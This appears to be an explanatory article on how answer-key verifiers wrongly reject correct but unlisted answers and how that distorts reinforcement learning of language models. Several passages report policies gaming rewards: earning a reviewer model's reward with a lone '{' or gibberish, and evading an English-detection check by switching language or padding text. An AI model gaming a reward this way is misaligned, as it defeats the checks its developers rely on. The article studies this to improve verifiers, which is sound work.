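# When automated verifiers treat unlisted answers as wrong

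## What it means for a verifier to assume its reference is complete

An automated verifier is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. Developers use verifiers to score language models on tests and to produce rewards for training them. Many verifiers compare the answer with a reference, which may be an answer key, a body of text, a database or a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object). These verifiers pass answers that agree with the reference and fail all others, including correct answers that the compilers of the reference left out.

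One question in Natural Questions-Open, a popular test of factual question answering, asks what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The answer key lists "Peking" but not "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct, so the usual scoring rule marks "Jicheng" wrong. That rule, exact match, ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and accepts an answer only if it appears in the key. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues open *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of how often this happens, with the Beijing example. They re-marked by hand twelve systems' answers to 301 of the questions. The accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 12.6% to 71.4% when it answered without worked examples. Gaps in the key explain only part of that jump, for reasons given below.

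### Closed and open worlds

In database theory, the closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever a reference does not contain is false. Raymond Reiter formalised it in 1978 as a method that adds the negation of every elementary statement the database does not imply. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, uses a similar rule called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the search for a proof of it fails. Reiter's method can produce a contradiction when a database contains an either-or statement. For example, "the parcel is in Leeds or in York" does not imply either city, so the method adds that the parcel is not in Leeds and not in York, which contradicts the original statement. Most answer keys are plain lists of facts, which never produce this contradiction, but they do leave out correct answers.

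The open-world assumption treats any statement missing from the reference as unknown. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the closed-world assumption by imagining an ideal knowledge base that holds every true statement about a domain. The closed-world assumption takes any statement missing from the actual knowledge base to be missing from the ideal one too, and therefore false.

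Their running example is a small base that records one citizenship for Marie Curie, Polish. Was she an Australian citizen? A closed-world reading gives "no", which happens to be right, and an open-world reading gives "unknown". Ask whether she was a French citizen and the closed-world reading gives "no" again, this time wrongly, because she held French and Russian citizenship as well. The base has one of her three citizenships, so its coverage of them is one third. (The database literature calls this ratio recall.)

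The closed-world assumption is sound in some domains. Razniewski and colleagues mention a company's database of its employees, student enrolment and the membership of major sports leagues. In each case, the same act creates the fact and the record of it. Someone becomes a student by completing the sign-up that adds them to the list, and a club that does not appear in the league table does not play in the league. The assumption is not sound for an encyclopedia or a general knowledge base, because its editors and programs copy from sources that are themselves incomplete. For example, nobody expects YAGO, a large knowledge base drawn from the web, to contain every American.

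One compromise is to assume that if a knowledge base lists at least one value for a relation, it lists them all. This works well for birthplaces but fails for Curie's citizenships.

A verifier cannot simply switch to the open-world assumption, because it could then confirm listed answers but never mark any answer wrong. A score of one or zero also cannot represent "unknown". Anyone who gives an unlisted answer a zero is therefore treating the reference as complete, often without having decided to.

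### Missing entries and failed matches

A correct answer that the verifier rejects is a false negative. It can come about in two ways, and they call for different repairs.

In a missing-entry error, the reference does not contain the correct answer. For example, Natural Questions-Open asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its reference omits the United States Postal Service, which is one. In a matching error, the reference contains the answer but the verifier fails to recognise it, for instance because one has "B. R. Ambedkar" and the other has "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". A better comparison method can fix the Ambedkar error but not the Postal Service error, because no entry in the reference means the same thing as "United States Postal Service". To fix that error, someone has to add the entry, or the verifier has to use knowledge from outside the reference.

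Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. In 50.3% of these, the answer and the key had the same meaning in different words. Another 20.6% came from list-style questions, whose keys do not give every acceptable answer (a few of these are also rewordings, so the figure is not an exact count of missing entries). When GPT-4 judged each answer with the key in view, the wrong rejections fell to 137. GPT-4 accepted most of the rewordings but still wrongly rejected about half of the answers to list-style questions, which is more than 10% of the original 493.

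*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (Scales, Schärli and Bousquet, 2025) describes a case in which the reference was incomplete and matching errors could not occur. The benchmark's questions ask for sets, such as action comedy films from Taiwan, and in the paper's experiments the model answers with Wikipedia page identifiers, which either match the reference or don't. Some answers marked wrong nevertheless looked correct and were "simply missing from the golden answer set". The benchmark's makers had generated the questions and answers from Wikipedia's category labels, so a film that no editor had filed in the right category could easily be left out. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet rebuilt the answer key by hand, and also removed listed answers that the evidence did not support.

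Published error rates seldom separate errors caused by incomplete answer keys from failures to match equivalent answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of the answers a mathematics checker had rejected were correct, but the causes they catalogue are matching errors, such as rejecting k < −5 when the key is (−∞, −5). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cite an experiment in which 16.4% of answers presumed wrong were right, either because keys were incomplete or because the equivalence check had failed, and that figure cannot be divided between the two causes.

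Keys can also be wrong, which is worse than being incomplete because the verifier then rejects the right answer and rewards a wrong one. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives an idea of how common faulty keys may be among hard medical questions. It audited 94 questions that all twelve tested models had missed and on which at least eight models gave the same answer. An AI auditor faulted the key in 59, and a second reviewer instructed to defend the key agreed. The faults include wrong keys, outdated keys, and questions with a second, equally defensible option, and only the last of these is a missing entry.

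### Looking an answer up and testing a property of it

Suppose a test asks for a prime number between 100 and 110. An answer key that lists only 101 rejects 103, 107 and 109, which are also correct. A program that tries to divide the answer by smaller numbers accepts all four because it doesn't rely on a list that could be incomplete. Proof checkers and unit tests, which run a submitted program on sample inputs, work similarly.

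Many property tests check conditions that are necessary for an answer to be correct but not sufficient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training method around this limitation, since failing such a test is evidence of error but passing doesn't show that the answer is correct. An incomplete answer key has the opposite weakness. If its entries are true, a match is strong evidence that an answer is correct, but the lack of a match may be very weak evidence that it is wrong.

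A proof checker avoids this problem better than most verifiers. Lean, the best-known one, is a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a program can verify step by step. If the program accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. If it rejects one, that means only that this particular proof does not work, not that the statement is false. However, as Epoch AI notes, confidence in an accepted proof depends on translating the problem into Lean correctly. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found some statements translated so badly that they were vacuous, and others that nobody could prove.

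The exponent of matrix multiplication shows how much it can matter whether a verifier looks up an answer or checks a proof. The exponent, written ω, measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations must grow with n when multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the record was near n^2.371. The result has n² entries, so ω cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues voicing "extreme confidence that ω=2" over the decades, but he was sceptical because he had seen no strong argument either way.

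The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reaches this exponent, and Shpilka (2026) has since worked through the method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, the company released a proof that no method can do better.

A test-setter in 2025 who asked specialists for the value of ω and put the majority view in an answer key would have marked 9/4 wrong and 2 right. Better matching would not have helped, because the key would have contained a false answer and lacked the true one. Lean has no stored value of ω to compare answers with. As Maier describes it, the formal statement defines an algorithm as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one step, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is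 that the best achievable exponent under these rules is 9/4. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the proof, which two separate checking programs accepted using only Lean's standard axioms. The formal version leaves out division and the exact constant in the written paper. Neither omission has much effect on the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not improve it, at least over infinite number systems.

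Few questions outside mathematics and programming have a test this good. Running a program on the name "Jicheng" can't show whether people once called Beijing that, so verifiers for factual questions look answers up instead.

### How many rejections are mistaken

How far should one trust a rejection, then? Say a model answers correctly with probability *p*, and the reference contains a share *c* of the correct answers it gives. Assume too that there are no matching errors and no false entries. The verifier then rejects every wrong answer, which is a share 1 − *p* of the total, together with the correct answers that the reference lacks, a share *p*(1 − *c*). Among all rejections, the mistaken ones make up

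$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and the reference covers 80% of the correct ones. The verifier accepts 48 correct answers and rejects the other 12 along with the 40 wrong ones, so 12 of its 52 rejections (23%) are mistaken. If the reference covers only 30% of the correct answers, the verifier rejects 42 of them along with the 40 wrong ones, and 51% of its rejections are mistaken.

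These are not false-negative rates. The false-negative rate is the share of *correct answers* that the verifier rejects, here simply 1 − *c*, so 20% in one case and 70% in the other. It does not depend on how good the model is. The share of mistaken rejections depends on it heavily:

| Model is right | Reference covers 80% (false-negative rate 20%) | Reference covers 30% (false-negative rate 70%) |
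|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 5% of rejections mistaken | 15% |
| 60% of the time | 23% | 51% |
| 90% of the time | 64% | 86% |

The same reference can work well enough for grading a weak model but be badly misleading about a strong one. Most of the weak model's rejected answers are wrong, but the strong model makes few real mistakes, so its rejected answers are largely correct ones that the reference omits.

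The share of rejections that are mistaken is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Xu and colleagues report the former, at 38.5%. If the verifier accepted no wrong answers, that figure would correspond to a false-negative rate of about 42% for a model that was right 60% of the time, and about 16% for one that was right 80% of the time.

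The share of correct answers that the reference contains, *c*, has to be measured on the answers the model actually gives, not on the whole domain. Suppose a domain has 1,000 true statements and the reference holds 300 of them. A model that mostly repeats famous facts may draw 90% of its correct answers from those 300, so *c* is 0.9 and, at *p* = 0.6, only 13% of rejections are mistaken. A model that looks for obscure facts might have a *c* of 0.1 against the same reference, and then 57% of rejections are mistaken. The reference's coverage of the domain is hard to estimate, and even a good estimate doesn't determine *c*. The direct way to measure *c* is to sample the model's answers, have people judge them without seeing the reference, and count how many of the correct ones the reference contains.

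### When the verdict becomes a reward

A mistaken rejection on a test only lowers the model's score, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it also changes the model. The term comes from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same question. The verifier marks each one, and training makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, usually through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group. If the verifier accepts "Peking" but rejects "Jicheng", a model that gives both answers will drift towards "Peking". Gupta and Joshi explain that the method is appealing because the reward is inexpensive, needs no human marking and seemed hard to game. It took hold in mathematics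 and programming, and developers are now extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing.

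## Mathematics checkers that reject correct answers

The programs that grade mathematical answers for training reject many correct ones, even though the closed-world assumption seems safe in mathematics, where many questions have exactly one answer. Most of these programs are rule-based, meaning they apply hand-written rules without a language model.

### From a written solution to a verdict

Suppose a question's key is 8/5 and a model writes a page of working that ends in 1.6. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four checkers, describes how a typical checker extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the key.

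To extract the answer, the program searches the response for an agreed marker. Developers usually tell the model to put its final answer inside a "boxed" command, which draws a frame around it in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. The program then copies whatever is inside the frame. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

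Normalising means removing differences that don't matter mathematically, such as extra spaces, dollar signs or a leading "x =". LaTeX also has two commands for writing a fraction at different sizes, and the program must treat them as the same. Somebody has to write a rule for each such difference, and any difference they overlook stays in the answer.

One of the checkers that Xin tested compares an answer with the key in up to three steps. It first checks whether the text is identical, which "1.6" and "8/5" are not. It then tries to read both as numbers and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, as 1.6 and 8/5 do. If that fails, it passes both expressions to SymPy, an algebra program, which can establish, for example, that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3. Because the numerical tolerance is proportional to the key, the checker also accepts answers that are off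 by one once the key reaches 10,000, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

None of these steps uses the question, so even a perfect comparison cannot rescue a correct answer that the key omits.

### What 226,000 rejections contained

The 38.5% figure from Xu and colleagues comes from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems with answer keys. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, answer each problem four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected answer with the key, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. About 87,000 answers passed. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake, which is good evidence that nearly all of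 the 87,000 match their keys. The check doesn't measure how many matching answers the two models missed.

The 38% figure is a share of the responses that Prime Verifier rejected, although the phrase in the paper's abstract, "over 38% of model-generated responses", reads as a share of all responses. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, and the 87,000 correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected are less than 9% of that. If the 774,000 responses outside the rejected group had all been correct and accepted, the false-negative rate would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. The real rate must be somewhat higher, because some of those 774,000 had no boxed answer and some accepted answers were presumably wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

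Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of mistaken rejections into seven classes with 31 subdivisions. The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer. For example, the checker rejected "stopped" when the key was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as 2/1 for 2:1. Among problems from CN_K12, a set of Chinese school exercises, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. Xu and colleagues also counted 1.3% as correct for a key of 1.27%, and 85.71 for a key of 600/7. A strict examiner might refuse both, so part of the 38.5% depends on how much rounding one allows.

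The researchers also looked for these errors in the training of two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The models trained on 5,000 difficult problems, generating eight responses to a problem at a time. Prime Verifier supplied the rewards, and the researchers later used the language-model annotation to find correct responses it had rejected. On average, about 20% of all responses were correct but rejected. By the end of training, this had happened at least once on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other.

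Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong on 50% of the problems, while the annotation showed no correct response on only 35%. When all eight responses to a problem get zero reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from and the problem has no effect on the model. So on roughly three in ten of the problems where Prime Verifier rejected every response, the model had answered correctly at least once and learned nothing from it. Mistaken rejections also tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

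### How recall changes with the subject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured checkers' precision and recall directly. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so a recall of 90% means a false-negative rate of 10%. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training datasets, gathered two responses to each question, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response matched the answer key. On a sample of 1,000 judgements, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators.

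The table gives the recall of three common checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model from the same family as the one Xu and colleagues used. The last column comes from another test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
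| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

VERL's checker mainly compares text, while the other two can interpret LaTeX. The paper's headline figure of 86% is VERL's average recall on the four mathematics collections. The other two average 92% and 93%.

Precision was at least 98% everywhere, including general science. An acceptance there is as trustworthy as in mathematics, but a rejection is much less reliable. If a model is right 60% of the time and the checker's recall is 47%, then 44% of its rejections are mistaken. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to more varied and less structured answers. They also found lower recall on stronger models' answers, which they explain by noting that the questions only those models can solve tend to have complicated answers that can be written in more ways. The comparison covered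 only small and mid-sized open models, so it is hard to tell how far recall would fall for the best current systems.

### Rewriting the key

Both of these measurements rely on language models to decide which rejections were mistaken. Xin avoided this by rewriting an answer key with a rule that cannot change its meaning and submitting the result as if it were a model's answer, so any rejection had to be a mistake.

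The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 keys and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. About 114,000 of those verdicts were on correct answers in forms the checker claims to handle, and the acceptance rates for these were 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8%. The two lowest rates both come from Math-Verify, set to look for LaTeX in one case and for plain expressions in the other. These two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, so a published benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers almost never report.

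Whitespace and punctuation were the main cause of failure in three of the four checkers. They account for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in its LaTeX setting, 74.1% in its plain setting, and about half for a simpler program that cleans up text and compares it. Typically, the checker accepts an expression but rejects it when a full stop is added. A developer can fix this in an afternoon, whereas writing a program that interprets every kind of LaTeX is hard.

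The checker with the three-stage comparison is the exception. It crashed or stopped without a verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and accepted all the rest. About half of the failures were on unreduced fractions such as 12/36. A missing verdict requires a different repair from a wrong rejection, but it has the same effect on a model in training if the developer's program scores it as zero.

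Xin's percentages don't measure recall on real answers, because the audit applies each rewriting wherever it can, and models write full stops inside the box much less often than that. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the rewritten keys in its LaTeX setting, but Huang and colleagues measured its recall on a model's own mathematical answers at 88% to 95%. About 2,000 of the keys were artificial, added because sets and intervals are rare in existing collections. Without them, the acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%.

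### Giving rejected answers a second hearing

A rule-based checker's acceptances are reliable but its rejections are not, so it makes sense to review only the rejections. Xu and colleagues built TinyV to do this by training a small Qwen language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples, half of them labelled correct. During reinforcement learning, Prime Verifier checks every answer first. If it rejects one, TinyV receives the question, the answer key and the model's answer, and can overrule the rejection. Adding TinyV made each training step take about 6% longer.

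To test the effect, they trained the same two 7-billion-parameter models with and without TinyV, on 5,000 problems that had produced mistaken rejections. The table shows the trained models' accuracy.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
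| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of that comes from HardVerify-Math, a test Xu and colleagues built from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Those averages may be too low, since Prime Verifier graded these tests and would have rejected correct answers in the forms that TinyV had rewarded. The experiment supports a large gain on questions whose answers are hard to check and a small, uncertain one elsewhere.

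Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement with Math-Verify and several reviewing models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests. With Math-Verify alone, the average was 55.0%. Adding DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a verifier, raised it to 57.3% and lengthened training time by 25.7%. The gain was larger in general science, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. There, a reviewer that another group had trained to verify answers raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

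They then tried to improve the general reasoning model by training it to verify answers. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but it worked less well as a source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had learned to earn the reward with a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish. With DeepScaleR as the training set, the best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above Math-Verify alone. With Skywork-OR1, accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% under Math-Verify alone.

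The untrained reviewer was also vulnerable, accepting 23.6% of the empty symbols that Huang and colleagues deliberately gave it. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this trick, so a stronger one might. xVerify, a model that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of the fake answers, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

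A reviewing model therefore recovers correct answers at the risk of adding false positives, which a policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false-positive rate. A language model that replaces the rules altogether can also reject more correct answers than the rules did. In the MATH-500 experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

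### Correct answers that the key leaves out

All the errors measured so far are matching errors, and the studies' methods could hardly have found any other kind. Xin's rewritten answers were all derived from the key. Xu and colleagues asked their annotators only whether an answer was equivalent to the key. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o, "You do not need to answer the question itself."

Suppose a question asks for a whole number greater than 1 whose square ends in the same digit as the number. The key is 5, and a model answers 6, which is also correct because 6² is 36. All of these studies would count a checker's rejection of 6 as correct, so their figures would be the same however many valid answers the keys omitted. TinyV has the same limitation, because its training labels came from annotators who compared answers with the key. It may sometimes accept a valid alternative, but its training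 discourages this.

Unlike the mathematics studies discussed so far, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) looked for correct answers that differed from the key. Zhu and Kang were investigating earlier reports that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. To get wrong keys, the earlier researchers had collected Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to DeepScaleR problems, keeping those that did not match the original key. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct.

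They then checked the whole collection. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original key and listed every correct answer it could find. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with this longer list, and GPT-5 rechecked any that still failed to match. Zhu and Kang inspected samples of GPT-5's judgements by hand, revised its instructions where it had erred, and found no errors in a final sample of 100. They removed 16.4% of the collection, leaving 12,769 problems. GPT-5 Pro had found that the key lacked a valid answer for 9.0% of the original problems.

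If all of that 9.0% falls within the 16.4%, missing entries caused 55% of the mistakes, more than failed matches did. That is probably an upper limit, because the 9.0% can include problems where the key is incomplete but the model's answer is still wrong, and those problems are not part of the 16.4%. GPT-5 Pro may also have listed some false alternatives. Zhu and Kang accepted this risk because they wanted to remove correct answers, and removing a few wrong ones as well only made the collection smaller. The manual inspection tested GPT-5's matching, not GPT-5 Pro's lists.

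The 16.4% here and the 38.5% for Prime Verifier come from different models, problems and checkers, so the difference between them doesn't show that DeepScaleR's keys are better. Zhu and Kang do show that incomplete keys are common enough in a standard mathematics collection to matter. Such keys affected the earlier experiments. With the correct answers removed, training on wrong keys gave 9 points lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on right ones, and did no better than rewarding the model just for putting something in a box.

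One possible repair is to ask a strong model to extend the key, as Zhu and Kang did. A more common precaution is to discard questions whose keys look unreliable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports faulty keys in its data. A language model solved each question once, then sixteen more times if necessary, and the question was kept if any solution matched the key. This filter removes many questions with wrong keys, along with some that are too hard for the model, but it does little about incomplete keys. If the key lists only 5 when 6 is also correct, and half of the solutions give each answer, the question passes the filter and training then penalises every 6.

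Discarding problems whose answers are hard to check can also lower a model's score. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems with plain, easily checked answers, it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 58.6% after training on harder-to-check problems with the same imperfect checker. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, so the checker may not fully explain the gap.

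Another approach dispenses with the verifier but relies even more heavily on the key. In VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, propose, the model writes its reasoning *z* for a question *x*, and the training program then inserts the key's answer *y*\* in place of the model's own. The reward is the probability that the model would have given that answer after that reasoning. This follows from exact match. If only *y*\* earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected reward for the reasoning is

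$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where π is the policy. Computing this probability directly gives the same average result as sampling an answer and checking it, with less random variation. But if the reasoning leads the model to answer 6 with probability 0.95 and 5 with probability 0.02, the reward is 0.02, although the reasoning is sound. The same happens to 1.6 when the key has 8/5.

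Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding answers to the key improves training. They sampled answers to 12,000 MATH problems from a model they had already trained and added those that Math-Verify accepted to the key as alternatives. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly better on four mathematics tests after training with the extended keys than with the originals. Because Math-Verify had matched every added answer to the original key, the additions were only other ways of writing listed answers, such as 1.6 for 8/5. The experiment therefore measures only the benefit of fixing matching errors that Math-Verify can already recognise. None of these studies measured the effect of training a model on keys expanded with valid answers that the original keys lacked.

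The choice of tests would also make such a difference hard to see. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for their main results because these are easy to mark, and VeriFree matched or slightly outperformed training with a language-model verifier. Each question has a fixed set of options with one marked as right, so a model that had stopped giving valid but unlisted answers would not score any lower.

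## What training does to answers a verifier always rejects

Suppose a model sometimes gives the answer in the key and sometimes gives a correct answer that isn't in the key. Reinforcement learning will eventually make the second answer rarer, even as the model's accuracy rises. This follows from how GRPO uses rewards to update the model.

### One question, eight responses

Take the question about Beijing's former name, and suppose the model answers it eight times. Two responses give "Peking", which the key lists. One gives "Jicheng", which is correct but missing from the key, and five give wrong names. The two "Peking" responses earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. GRPO converts each reward *r* into an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes that response up or down:

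$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each "Peking" response gets an advantage of +1.73. "Jicheng" gets −0.58, the same as the five wrong names. If the key had listed "Jicheng", its advantage would have been +1.29.

Over many such groups, what matters is how likely the model is to give each answer. Treat the policy as a choice between a listed answer with probability 0.3, an unlisted correct answer with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Only the listed answer earns a reward, so the average reward is 0.3. A basic update changes each option by the learning rate times

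$$\pi\,(r - \bar r)$$

where π is the option's probability and r̄ is the average reward. The table leaves out the learning rate.

| Answer | Probability | Change with the incomplete key | Change with a complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 0.3 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| Correct but unlisted | 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The unlisted answer loses less than the wrong one only because it started with less. Both shrink by the same proportion.

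*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, shows that these figures are changes in probability if the training method limits how far each step moves the policy's probabilities. Without that limit, they are changes in the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. In that case, the unlisted answer's probability rises slightly at first, because the wrong answers lose so much probability that a little of it goes to the unlisted one. Once the listed answer's probability passes about 0.34, the unlisted answer's probability falls too.

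A real network doesn't store each answer separately, so training on one question also affects its answers to others. If the missing answers share a feature the model can recognise, such as being archaic names, the model may learn to avoid such answers even on questions that weren't in its training data.

If the key contains none of the correct answers that the model gives, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers either, all eight rewards are zero and GRPO doesn't push the model toward or away from the correct answer. This happened on many of the problems that Xu and colleagues studied. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups of answers. A key that lists one of several correct answers can therefore suppress the others more than a key that lists none of them.

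### Learning to avoid rejection

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a verifier rejects correct answers according to a fixed rule. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct answer to any such sum, so the researchers could give the models faulty rewards and still measure their true accuracy. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions with four responses to each.

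Models trained with a perfect verifier often used the LaTeX code that starts a displayed formula. One faulty verifier rejected every response that contained this code, and another rejected every response without it. For comparison, the researchers also tried verifiers that made random errors and verifiers that accepted any response containing a certain word. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new questions.

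| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects responses with displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses without displayed formulas | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

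Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives delay learning but have little effect on final performance. The model first stops doing what the verifier rejects, and from then on the rewards are accurate. Three of the four results for format rules fit this well. The fourth, OLMo's 84.6%, is nearly nine points below the result with a perfect verifier. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but we can't tell from this experiment because the learning rate shrank towards zero over the 500 steps.

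They also tried a verifier that rejected every response in English. At the start it rejected almost all correct answers, yet both models still learned to do the sums after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo put repetitive English words into its responses, which caused the language-detection program to classify them as something other than English.

In all these runs, a model could keep its answer and change only how it presented it, since 79.637 is the same number in Chinese. But if the verifier's list omits "Jicheng", the model earns nothing for that answer in any format or language, and can get the reward only by answering "Peking". Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain can at best reach a plateau because the model gets no useful signal there, but they did not test this.

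Training with an incomplete key can almost eliminate one correct answer while only delaying gains in accuracy. The three-option example shows this if training continues, using the update in the table, until wrong answers fall to 2%. With a complete key, the model then gives the first correct answer 73.5% of the time and the second 24.5%. With the incomplete key, training takes about 7% longer to reach that point, and the model gives the first answer 97.7% of the time and the second 0.3%. Accuracy is 98% in both cases, so a plot of accuracy alone would show a short delay and a full recovery.

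The verifier will also seem to have improved. It rejects a quarter of the model's correct answers at the start but only about 0.3% by the end, because the model has almost stopped giving the correct answer that the verifier rejects. The false-negative rate fell in the same way in the English experiment. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a verifier's error rates on the model's own responses at both the start and the end of training. This is good advice, but if the reference is incomplete, a falling false-negative rate can be a sign that training has suppressed correct answers. Counting how often the model still gives particular unlisted answers would distinguish this from a real improvement in the verifier.

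The loss may also be hard to reverse. If the model answers "Jicheng" 10% of the time, that answer appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight, but at 0.3% it appears in fewer than 3% of groups. If someone then adds "Jicheng" to the key, the model will rarely give that answer and so will rarely be rewarded for it.

### The case for a strict but imperfect verifier

There is a good argument that errors of this size don't matter much, and that a verifier which rejects too much is safer than one which accepts too much. Rad and colleagues provide the theory. They summarise a verifier by a single number,

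$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

which is also the difference between the verifier's chances of accepting a correct response and a wrong one. Correct responses therefore earn *J* more reward on average than wrong ones. If *p* is the probability of a wrong response, then in the simplest version of their model it changes over time as

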